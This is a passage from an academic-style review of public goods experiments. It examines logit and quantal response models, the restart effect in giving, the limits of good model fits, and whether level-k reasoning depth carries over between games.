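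The logit rule is what a player gets by maximising expected earnings minus a cost of departing from random choice. One can replace random choice with any other starting distribution $q$, and the rule becomes

$$\Pr(x) \propto q(x)\,\exp\bigl(\pi^e(x)/\mu\bigr).$$

If $q$ is the player's own distribution from the previous round, each round multiplies each probability by the same factor as in the round before. Starting from random choice, this gives exactly the path of steadily rising precision described above. The same decline could therefore come from a player who becomes more careful or from one who is equally reluctant each round to leave old habits.

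This penalty, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, does not depend on how far apart the gifts are. For somebody used to giving 10 tokens, 11 is as large a departure as 20, and any amount with no probability in $q$ can never be chosen. Evans and colleagues propose using the Wasserstein distance instead, which measures how much probability has to move and how far. The penalty for moving from 10 tokens to 11 is then a tenth of the penalty for moving from 10 to 20.

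They compare the measures on the experimental data but do not fit a model of choice, so it is still unclear whether the proposal predicts gifts better than logit. In the linear game, its success would depend on how the cost of changing a gift is defined. If the player starts from their last gift and pays a cost proportional to the size of the change, cutting one token is either always worth the cost or never, so the player stays put or drops straight to zero. If the cost grows with the square of the change, the player cuts by the same small amount every round. With a cost of 0.6 tokens times the squared change, this amount is half a token, close to the average decline. Neither version makes the player give more, so the many increases in the data would have to come from another source of noise.

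Part of the stickiness that Evans and colleagues measure also comes from how they define a strategy. They treat each person's strategy as the record of all their gifts so far, and that record changes less with each round, even for a player who chooses at random.

Some players change their contributions in large jumps rather than small steps. Hausladen and colleagues grouped the contribution paths of 2,938 people by shape and found that 21.4% frequently switched between cooperating and defecting. These switches are almost invisible in the smooth average decline. Hausladen and colleagues interpret them as changes of intention, and point out that such players often return to cooperating on their own after a brief defection.

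### Starting the game again

In *Why Free Ride* (1988), Andreoni let people finish a ten-round game and then announced more rounds. Giving jumped back up. Croson found the same in *Partners and Strangers Revisited* (1996). Both found the jump whether groups stayed together or changed every round.

This restart effect is hard to explain with most of the accounts above. In the noisy adjustment process, the next gift depends on the current one and the payoffs, and an announcement changes neither. If people give less because they have become more precise or moved up a level, a restart would require them to become less precise or move back down. A player who has learned that smaller gifts earn more has no reason to unlearn it. Fischbacher and Gächter's belief rule doesn't produce a jump either, but it would with a small change. If people expect others to make a fresh start, conditional cooperators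 will give more. Arifovic and Ledyard's simulated players will also start again at around half the endowment if the announcement makes them refill their collections at random, although the learning process itself gives no reason why it should.

Strategic giving may also explain the decline. In a group that stays together, even a selfish player may give early on to keep the others giving, then stop near the end. Extra rounds would bring this motive back. It should be absent when groups change every round, but Anderson and colleagues note that the evidence conflicts. Changing groups gave more than fixed ones in Andreoni's experiment and less in Croson's.

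Burton-Chellew (2022), in *The restart effect in social dilemmas shows humans are self-interested not altruistic*, replicated the jump in giving after a restart, but it disappeared when players could not see one another's gifts and so could not influence one another. Altruism, warm glow or a burst of carelessness would have raised giving even then. The result is easier to reconcile with conditional cooperation, because players who know that nobody can see any gifts may not expect the others to start high again.

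The jump persisted when players knew that their partners were computers programmed to repeat human decisions. Such partners cannot respond to attempts to influence them. Burton-Chellew concludes that the effect comes from self-interest combined with mistaken beliefs about the payoffs. If so, people are giving strategically in a game they have misunderstood. Logit players never make this kind of error because their mistakes have no purpose, and level-0 players never make it because they have no strategy.

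Evidence from outside the laboratory suggests a different explanation. Sabin, Klinowski and Reed-Tsochas (*Punctuated decline of human cooperation*, 2026) followed 1,589 groups of borrowers in Sierra Leone for up to five years. Each group, typically of five people, had to repay a joint loan in monthly instalments, and all members lost access to credit if the group fell short. Among groups that went on to another loan, the share of each instalment paid within 30 days fell by an average of 0.64 percentage points a month during a loan and rose by 4.24 points when the next one began. After each restart, the decline was faster than before.

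If learning were the cause, the opposite should happen, because experienced borrowers have less to learn and no reason to return to their old payment rates. Sabin and colleagues also argue against strategic behaviour and changes in ability to pay as explanations. Borrowers told interviewers that they had become "relaxed" or "tired of paying". However, these restarts involved more than Andreoni's. Staff reminded members of their joint responsibilities before each new loan, and the group had to reach a threshold, so a selfish member could have good reason to pay.

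## What a good fit shows and does not show

Some of the good fits so far are weak evidence for the models. A steadily rising precision reproduced the decline in giving because one free number can always match one slope, and a precision fitted separately to each volunteer's dilemma matched most treatments exactly. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, showed that unless the researcher restricts the noise, quantal response equilibrium can reproduce any behaviour in which each player chooses every option some of the time. This holds in any normal-form game, where players choose once, at the same time, from a list of options.

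### Noise that can fit anything

Suppose a player in the running example has a single token. Keeping it earns 1 and giving it returns 0.4, so a selfish player is always 0.6 better off keeping it. In the general version of the model, each option's payoff includes a random disturbance that averages zero, and the player picks the option with the higher total. Suppose the disturbance to keeping is always 0, while the disturbance to giving is +1 four times out of five and −4 otherwise, which averages zero. Giving is then worth 1.4 four times out of five, more than the 1 from keeping, so 80% of selfish players give.

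Requiring both disturbances to have the same distribution does not help if they can depend on each other. Suppose the disturbance to keeping is equally likely to be any number from −2.5 to 2.5. The disturbance to giving is 1 higher, or 4 lower if adding 1 would take it above 2.5. Both disturbances are then uniform over the same range, but the disturbance to giving is higher 80% of the time, and again 80% give. Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, use the same two constructions to make a player choose the worse of two options with any desired frequency.

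These disturbances look contrived if they represent mistakes, but less so if they represent tastes. For example, four in five players might enjoy giving and the rest might strongly dislike it. The model then differs little from one in which warm glow varies across people.

### What makes the theory testable

Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game means little without further assumptions about the noise, not that the theory is wrong. Logit is one such assumption, but how much it rules out depends on the game. It rules out little in the volunteer's dilemma, where each treatment yields only one number to match. It rules out more in the running example, where a logit curve for selfish players can match the shares of people giving each of 21 amounts only if those shares fall exponentially as the amount rises.

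Adding options to a game does not always make it a stricter test of a model. McKelvey and Palfrey studied a game in which each player has three options, one of them so risky that logit players avoid it at nearly any precision. Changing precision, the model's single parameter, then only shifts players between the other two options, and it can produce almost any split in which the equilibrium option is at least as common as the other. Haile and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers work out the full range of behaviour a model allows before judging how well it fits.

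Goeree and colleagues replied by defining a regular quantal response equilibrium. It allows any rule for noisy choice that meets four conditions:

- Players choose every option some of the time.
- Small changes in payoffs cause only small changes in choices.
- Players choose an option more often when its payoff rises and the other payoffs stay the same.
- Players choose options with higher expected payoffs more often than options with lower ones.

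Independent disturbances with the same distribution for every option satisfy these conditions, provided they can take any value.

They illustrate the restrictions with a game in which Row wants to match Column's choice and Column wants to avoid a match. Row chooses Up or Down, and Column chooses Left or Right. Each wins or loses 1, except that Row wins 9 when the choices are Up and Left. Column should be indifferent when Row plays Up half the time, and Row should be indifferent when Column plays Left one sixth of the time. If both choose better options more often than worse ones, Row must play Up at least half the time and Column must play Left between one sixth and one half of the time. One sixth of all possible pairs of frequencies satisfy this. If the prize is 0 instead of 9, the allowed frequencies overlap with the first set only where both players choose each option half the time. The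 two games together therefore test the theory even if the noise changes between them.

The requirement that players choose better options more often also produces the half-endowment ceiling in the linear game, where it is very strict. Each gift from 1 to 20 tokens must be less common than the gift one token smaller, and only one of about $5\times10^{19}$ possible rankings of the 21 gifts satisfies this. Players violated such a ranking in Recalde, Riedl and Vesterlund's piecewise-linear games, where more people gave 10 dollars than 9, although the tenth dollar always lowered the giver's earnings. The samples were small, but a selfish regular equilibrium does not allow this pattern.

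A model can explain such choices by letting some options have more variable disturbances than others. Goeree and colleagues consider three options that pay 1, 2 and 3, where only the option that pays 1 has a highly variable disturbance. Players choose the worst and best options about half the time each and almost never choose the middle one. Something similar could happen with giving, because people may feel more strongly about giving everything than about giving 9 dollars out of 10. Goeree and colleagues say they know of no systematic evidence of choices that break the ranking, but Haile and colleagues consider equal disturbances too restrictive in many settings.

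Haile and colleagues prefer tests that compare games and assume that the noise has the same distribution in each. Under this assumption, selfish players in the linear game give more as $m$ rises, whatever the distribution. But no such distribution lets the selfish model explain the experiment with separate returns, where people gave more when only the others' return rose.

Another of their tests removes options. If the experimenter stops players from giving more than 10 of their 20 tokens, the share giving each amount from 0 to 10 should stay the same or rise. The test is easy to run in the linear game because a selfish player's comparison between two gifts does not depend on what others do. People who like to give half of the maximum might fail it by moving from 10 tokens to 5.

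### Carrying the error parameter to another game

If $\mu$ measures how carefully people choose, the same people should have a similar $\mu$ in similar games. In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues argue that using the same model for all treatments is the norm, which makes the theory easier to refute, but Haile and colleagues had reported that researchers typically estimate a new $\mu$ for each treatment. Researchers have done both with public goods games. In other games, holding the noise fixed has given mixed results. A single noise distribution explained how choices changed with payoffs in the traveler's dilemma, a game in which two players each try to name a slightly lower amount than the other. In a study of auctions, a formal test rejected a fixed distribution.

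Values of $\mu$ are hard to compare across experiments because $\mu$ is an amount of money and the stakes differ. Anderson, Goeree and Holt estimated it at 2.6 cents, with endowments worth 25 to 62 cents. The estimate from the experiment with separate returns was 19 cents, with endowments worth $1.25. In one of the piecewise-linear games, where endowments were worth $10, a value of 60 cents matched the share of equilibrium choices. These values differ 23-fold in cents but only about fourfold as a share of the endowment, from 4 to 15%.

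The table shows how this affects predictions of average gifts, out of 25 tokens, in three treatments of the experiment with separate returns. All the predictions use the altruism parameter of 0.067 that Anderson and colleagues estimated. The first also keeps their error parameter of 2.6 cents. The other two set the error parameter at 5% and 10% of the new endowment, which is close to its share of the old endowments.

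| Cost per token, total benefit to others | Observed | $\mu$ = 2.6 cents | $\mu$ = 5% of endowment | $\mu$ = 10% of endowment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 cents, 6 cents | 4.9 | 0.6 | 1.9 | 4.2 |
| 1 cent, 2 cents | 6.7 | 2.5 | 6.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 cent, 18 cents | 14.3 | 16.7 | 14.3 | 13.4 |

Keeping $\mu$ fixed in cents gives poor predictions, and scaling it with the endowment works much better. Refitting $\mu$ to the new game would give a closer match, but the model would then no longer predict how much people give in that game.

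Goeree and colleagues suggest a power rule for games in which errors grow with the stakes. The probability of choosing an option is proportional to its payoff raised to some power, so multiplying all payoffs by ten does not change the probabilities. The rule fitted better than logit in an experiment on risky choices, where raising the stakes from a few dollars to several hundred did not make choices less noisy.

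Under the power rule, unlike under logit, a selfish player's choice in the linear game also depends on how much the others give. If the others give nothing, a player in the running example earns 20 tokens by keeping everything and 8 by giving everything. With a power of 2, giving everything is then 16% as likely as giving nothing. If the others give all 60 of their tokens, the two payoffs are 44 and 32, and giving everything is 53% as likely as giving nothing. Selfish, noisy players would therefore give more when they expect others to give more, and would look like conditional cooperators.

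### Whether a person has a level

An average level $\tau$ of 1.5 fit twenty rounds of the volunteer's dilemma well, but 0.55 fit Franzen's one-shot version better, and matching first-round giving in the linear game requires about 0.02. Differences in currency cannot explain this variation because $\tau$ has no units. If levels describe people, a person's level measured in one game should predict what that person does in another.

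Georganas, Healy and Weber (2015), in *On the persistence of strategic sophistication*, tested whether a person's level carries over between two families of games. In the undercutting games, players gain by choosing slightly below their opponent. In the guessing games, each player tries to guess a multiple of the other's guess. People's levels in the two families were uncorrelated, and knowing which of two people had the higher level in one family did not help predict who would have the higher level in the other. Levels were fairly consistent among the undercutting games but not among the guessing games. When they changed a guessing game so that it had a dominant strategy, few people chose it and overall behaviour hardly changed. Something similar may happen in the linear public goods game, where many people also miss or reject the dominant strategy.

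Cooper, Fatas and colleagues (2024), in *Consistent depth of reasoning in level-k models*, looked for consistent depth of reasoning within closely related games, using twenty games in five classes. One was a traveler's dilemma in which both players claim an amount from 110 to 200. Both receive the lower claim, but the player who made it earns a bonus and the other pays a penalty. Each player's bonus and penalty are either 20 or 80, and can differ from the other player's. A level-1 player, who expects a random claim, claims 160 or 170 if their own bonus is 20 and 110 if it is 80. A level-2 player tries to undercut a level-1 player, so their claim depends on the other player's bonus instead of their own.

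Only about 20% of people followed either pattern consistently within a class, and almost nobody did so in all three classes that allowed this test. Cooper and colleagues then fitted a model with noisy choice and classed 89% of people as switching levels. About half of these switchers changed level from game to game, and the rest only between classes. Requiring each person to keep a single level made the estimated noise much larger. Some of the noise in fitted models may therefore come from people whose depth of reasoning changes.

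The level-k model can still predict how a group behaves if the share of people at each level stays the same while individuals move between levels. When Cooper and colleagues fitted their model to four of the classes, it predicted the overall pattern of choices in the fifth well. The fifth class always consisted of auctions with many dominated options, which people rarely chose. This suggests that the high level of giving in the linear game does not come from a general failure to notice dominated options.

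### Levels that respond to incentives and opponents

Alaoui and Penta (2014), in *Endogenous Depth of Reasoning*, offer a reason why levels change. In their model, people behave as if they weigh the effort of another step of reasoning against what it might gain them. They can also play a lower level than they have worked out. Someone who has worked out four steps will use only two if they think their opponent has stopped after one.

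One experiment used a version of the 11–20 game. Students were grouped by field of study or test score, told which group their opponent came from, and offered bonuses of different sizes. Their choices reflected more steps of reasoning when the bonus was larger and when they believed their opponents were more sophisticated. The opponent's group mattered more when the bonus was small. A low level in one experiment may therefore reflect low stakes or a low opinion of the other players.

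The same idea could explain a larger share of level-0 players when $m$ is higher. Compared with giving 10 tokens in the running example, giving nothing earns 6 more when $m$ is 0.4 but only 2.5 more when $m$ is 0.75, so the first step of reasoning is less worth the effort. But unless researchers measure that effort in another game, they can choose a value for it that fits any share of level-0 players. Alaoui and Penta avoid this problem by fitting one free parameter to a single game and using it to predict behavior in several others, including coordination games and the traveler's dilemma.

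### Auctions and repeated games

Rasooly (2021), in *Going... going... wrong*, tested level-k in auctions designed so that it and equilibrium predict different bids. In one of them, all bidders pay their bids, even if they lose. Suppose bids and the value of winning can be any whole number from 0 to 15. Against one opponent who bids at random, raising a bid by 1 adds a sixteenth to the chance of winning. This is worth at most 15/16 and costs 1, so a level-1 player bids nothing. Level-2 players mostly bid 1, and level-3 players mostly bid 2. In equilibrium, people with the highest values bid about half of what winning is worth to them.

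In Rasooly's auctions, people bid much more than levels 1 to 3 predict, and equilibrium was more accurate. When Rasooly allowed any level, the estimated levels were typically between 30 and 35, which nobody could plausibly reach by reasoning. They bore almost no relation to the same people's levels in an 11–20 game, and people almost never mentioned reasoning about other people's reasoning when they explained their bids. Level-k goes wrong in these auctions in much the same way as in the linear game. In both, a player who expects others to behave randomly loses money on every token spent, so the model predicts choices at or near zero.

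Researchers can use repeated games to measure depth of reasoning even when every level above 0 makes the same choice in a single round, as in the prisoner's dilemma. *Identifying level-k reasoning in repeated games* (Gill and Rosokha, 2026) applies levels to strategies for the whole repeated game. It uses data from 394 students who played 25 repeated dilemmas, each with a 75% chance of continuing after every round. Before each dilemma, students chose one of ten strategies, such as always defecting or copying the partner's last move. In the first and last dilemmas, they also reported what they expected others to choose.

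A level-1 player thinks the ten strategies are equally likely, and a level-2 player expects others to act on that belief. Both may always defect, so Gill and Rosokha needed the reported beliefs to tell them apart. They classed a substantial share of students as level 1 or level 2. Students with higher scores on a reasoning test were more likely to be level 2, and more students were level 2 in the last dilemma than in the first. Gill and Rosokha set the error tolerance of the classification to maximise the number of students who fit exactly one level. This choice favours the model, but the results held at other tolerances.

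### Predicting games outside the sample

A model with more parameters almost always better fits the data used to estimate it, so Wright and Leyton-Brown scored models on data they had held back. Stahl and Wilson's model scored best overall and was best or nearly best in each of the ten studies.

The earlier model predicted well, but its parameter estimates made little sense as descriptions of how people think. A model can therefore predict well even when its parameters do not describe people's reasoning. This led Wright and Leyton-Brown to try many variations, and they found a simpler model that predicted better. It combines noisy choice with a cognitive hierarchy whose levels follow a Poisson distribution.

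Evans and Prokopenko (2021), in *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency*, use a model in which one parameter sets how noisy choices are and another sets how quickly a person's capacity for reasoning runs out at deeper steps. They report that parameter values fitted to one set of data also work well on new data.

Rogers and colleagues had already shown that cognitive hierarchy and quantal response equilibrium belong to the same family of models. In one version, each person has their own precision $\lambda$ and believes that everyone else is less precise. A group with zero precision chooses at random, like level 0. As the precision of the other groups increases without limit, they respond perfectly to the groups below them, as in the cognitive hierarchy model. If everyone instead has the same precision and knows it, the result is an ordinary quantal response equilibrium.

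In the linear game, the cognitive hierarchy model and ordinary logit equilibrium differ only in how precision varies between people. The cognitive hierarchy model gives some people no precision and the rest perfect precision, while logit equilibrium gives everyone the same moderate amount. Data from the linear game can show which pattern is closer to the truth, but not whether people underestimate one another.

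### Few of these tests use public goods games

Wright and Leyton-Brown's ten studies use only two-player games. The tests of whether levels persist use guessing, undercutting and price-setting games, auctions and similar contests, and Alaoui and Penta's experiment uses the 11–20 game. None of these is a public goods game. The closest is Gill and Rosokha's repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose between two actions in every round.

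The ranking of models in these studies may therefore not hold for public goods games. Wright and Leyton-Brown expect similar results with more players, because earlier work suggests that people reason about larger groups as if they faced a single opponent, but they did not test this. Public goods games also give people a reason to care about the other players' earnings, which matters much less in a guessing game or an auction. A model that ignores those earnings can fit best in other games and still explain contributions poorly.

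The attempts to predict new public goods data have been small. The test of the logarithmic altruism model had twelve students, and Breitmoser's test had three treatments. Neither measured a person's level or precision in another kind of game and used it to predict how much that person would give. Testing levels this way would require a threshold game or a pool with a falling return, because every selfish player above level 0 gives nothing in the linear game.
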